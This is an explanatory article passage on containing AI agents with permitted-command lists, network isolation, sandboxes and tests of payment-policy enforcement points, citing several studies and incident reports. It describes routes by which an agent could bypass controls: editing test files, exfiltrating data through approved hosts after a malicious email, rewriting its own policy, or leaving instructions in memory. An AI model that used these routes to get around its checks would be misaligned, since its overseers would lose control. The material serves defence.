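The study covers only the routes on the list, which is its main limit. If the company forgets to list another agent that can make payments, every check can pass while that route stays open. The method also doesn't define what free-form shell commands do, so Zhu and Wang advise replacing them with narrow typed operations or excluding them from the method's stated protection. It also relies on the receiving systems to report their state and actions accurately.

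The evidence is also limited because the scenarios were synthetic and the inputs were already divided into fields, so the tests left out the difficult job of interpreting a real screen. The two programs were built for the study rather than taken from working agent products. Zhu and Wang have kept the code, scenarios and results private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The perfect score therefore shows only that the software follows its specification on these cases.

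### Permitted and forbidden commands

Coding and maintenance agents often need a terminal, so their operators can't always follow the advice to exclude free-form commands. An operator can restrict the terminal with a list of forbidden commands or a list of permitted ones. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker accepts a few prohibitions as a first step but recommends listing the permitted commands, because a coding agent will eventually use a command that nobody thought to forbid.

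Suppose a machine has 1,500 programs installed and the agent's job needs 12. A list of permitted programs has 12 entries, and someone can review each of them. A list of forbidden programs requires a correct decision about each of the other 1,488, and another decision whenever an update installs a new one. Different programs can also have the same effect, so forbidding the usual command for deleting a file doesn't stop the agent from using another program to delete, replace or empty it. Gaps in a permitted list are also easier to notice, because the agent stops and asks when it needs a program that isn't listed.

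Thakker's list of permitted actions for a coding agent includes running the project's own build, test and formatting tools, running commands that read the version history, and editing files inside one copy of the project. Anything else needs a person's approval. The agent cannot open files that hold secrets, even inside the project, and the session ends when it reaches a cap on spending or running time.

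A permitted command can do more than its name suggests. For example, the project's test command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may be able to edit those files. The list of permitted commands controls which programs the agent starts, but not everything those programs do. Thakker therefore wants firewalls and the identity system to enforce network and credential rules, so that those rules hold even if the agent gets around its command policy.

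### Network limits and isolated environments

A network restriction can close several routes at once. If the agent's machine can connect only to the company's gateway, its browser, scripts and command line can reach the payment service only through that gateway. The route through another agent stays open if the gateway lets the two agents exchange messages.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares this with weaker methods. A wrapper covers only the tools that developers remember to route through it. A program that scans the agent's code can find some direct calls but misses calls inside third-party software. Network rules in the operating system apply to all of a confined process's traffic, whichever code produced it. They don't cover files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine, which need their own restrictions.

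Thakker would start every agent with no network access and add only what it needs. He asks whether a single agent has private data, reads material from people outside the operator's control, and can send data out. If it does all three, one malicious email can be enough to move data out of the company. The invoice agent does, because it has purchase records, reads strangers' invoices and can send email. The company could replace the agent's general email access with a tool that sends only fixed questions to addresses in the supplier file.

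For agents that do need a connection, Thakker recommends allowing only a list of exact hosts, enforced where the agent cannot edit it. Public package registries are a common gap because companies often allow connections to them. He would instead send agents to an internal repository, where staff can hold back unreviewed releases.

A list of approved hosts does not control what the agent sends to them. A request to an approved host can carry confidential data in the web address, and Thakker doubts that inspecting traffic will catch every case. He would require approval before an agent that has read untrusted material sends data out or takes a consequential action.

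An isolated environment, or sandbox, also separates the agent's code from other files and programs. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner says organizations can build one from firewall rules and network segmentation, which divides a network into separate parts. She advises checking for open ports that could let the agent connect to something outside. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix lets his agents communicate only with specific targets through specific ports.

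Isolation is stronger when it doesn't depend on a single control. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, the company had given its evaluation agents no direct internet access but found that this wasn't enough to isolate them. It then began using independent layers of network controls to restrict outbound connections to approved destinations. Two firewalls that take their settings from the same file would not be independent, because one wrong line could disable both.

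Operators can discard a sandbox after each job, along with anything a hijacked agent has changed inside it, but this does not remove what the agent wrote elsewhere. Thakker warns that an attacker's instruction may survive in the agent's memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, and affect the next session. After an incident, operators should revoke the agent's credentials and clean everything it could write to.

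A sandbox does not enforce the $500 limit, because a $900 payment can leave through the approved connection. The enforcement point at the other end of that connection still has to block the payment.

### When the enforcement point fails

Some software lets actions through when the policy service does not respond, as Microsoft's policy tool does if an operator sets it to "proceed" on errors. To test for this, the operator stops the policy service in a test copy of the system and has the agent submit a $10 payment to an approved supplier. The policy would normally allow this payment, but it should fail or wait because the service has not approved it. The operator should repeat the test with a slow response, an error message and an unavailable running total, since the code may handle each problem differently.

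*Governed MCP* also compares the results of such tests with the gateway's own counts of requests and refusals. If the operator submits ten calls and the gateway counts nine, one call may have bypassed the gateway. The company also needs another way to pay urgent bills during an outage, such as having the clerk pay under her own login. Otherwise, staff may switch off the check to pay them.

An enforcement point also fails if the agent's account can edit the policy. To test for this, the operator should log in with the agent's credential, not an administrator's, and try to raise the limit from $500 to $501 in the policy file, the gateway's settings and the payment service. The operator should also try to add a supplier and to give the agent's account another permission. Each attempt should fail, leave the stored value unchanged and appear in a log that the agent cannot alter. A policy file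 that the agent can read but not write is still unsafe if the agent can replace the program that loads it.

The same rule applies to network boundaries. OpenAI's changes include technical controls to stop workloads from altering their own boundaries or creating new outbound paths.

Misconfiguration can leave a working check unconnected to the actions it should control, as happened with Knight Capital's position limit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluation environments that the company and a partner wrongly assumed had no internet access. The company has since asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends having the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation, without internet access and under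 close human supervision.

The invoice agent's operator can test the connection with a payment that the policy must refuse. In the live system, the agent's account tries to send $5,001 to another account the company owns, once by each route on the list. Every attempt should fail and leave the balance unchanged. If one succeeds, the company has found an open route, and the money has only moved between its own accounts.

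A refused test payment shows that the limit works only if the limit caused the refusal. An expired password could also stop the payment, even if the limit were not connected. The operator should check the log for the reason and, on routes the agent is supposed to use, send a $1 payment that should succeed. An isolated environment needs a similar pair of tests, with one connection to an approved address and one to an address the network should block.

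Thakker wants automated tests of known routes to run whenever someone adds a tool or a connector, because each addition changes what the agent can reach. OpenAI is adding programs that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

These tests cover only the routes somebody has listed. To find others, the company can match every payment on its bank statement to a decision in the gateway's log or to a staff member who confirms making it. A payment with neither may have bypassed the gateway. Zhu and Wang similarly recommend combining records of the routes with receipts from the system that carries out the action. Matching finds an unknown route only after money has left, so the company should do it at least daily and keep the $2,000 cap in the payment service.
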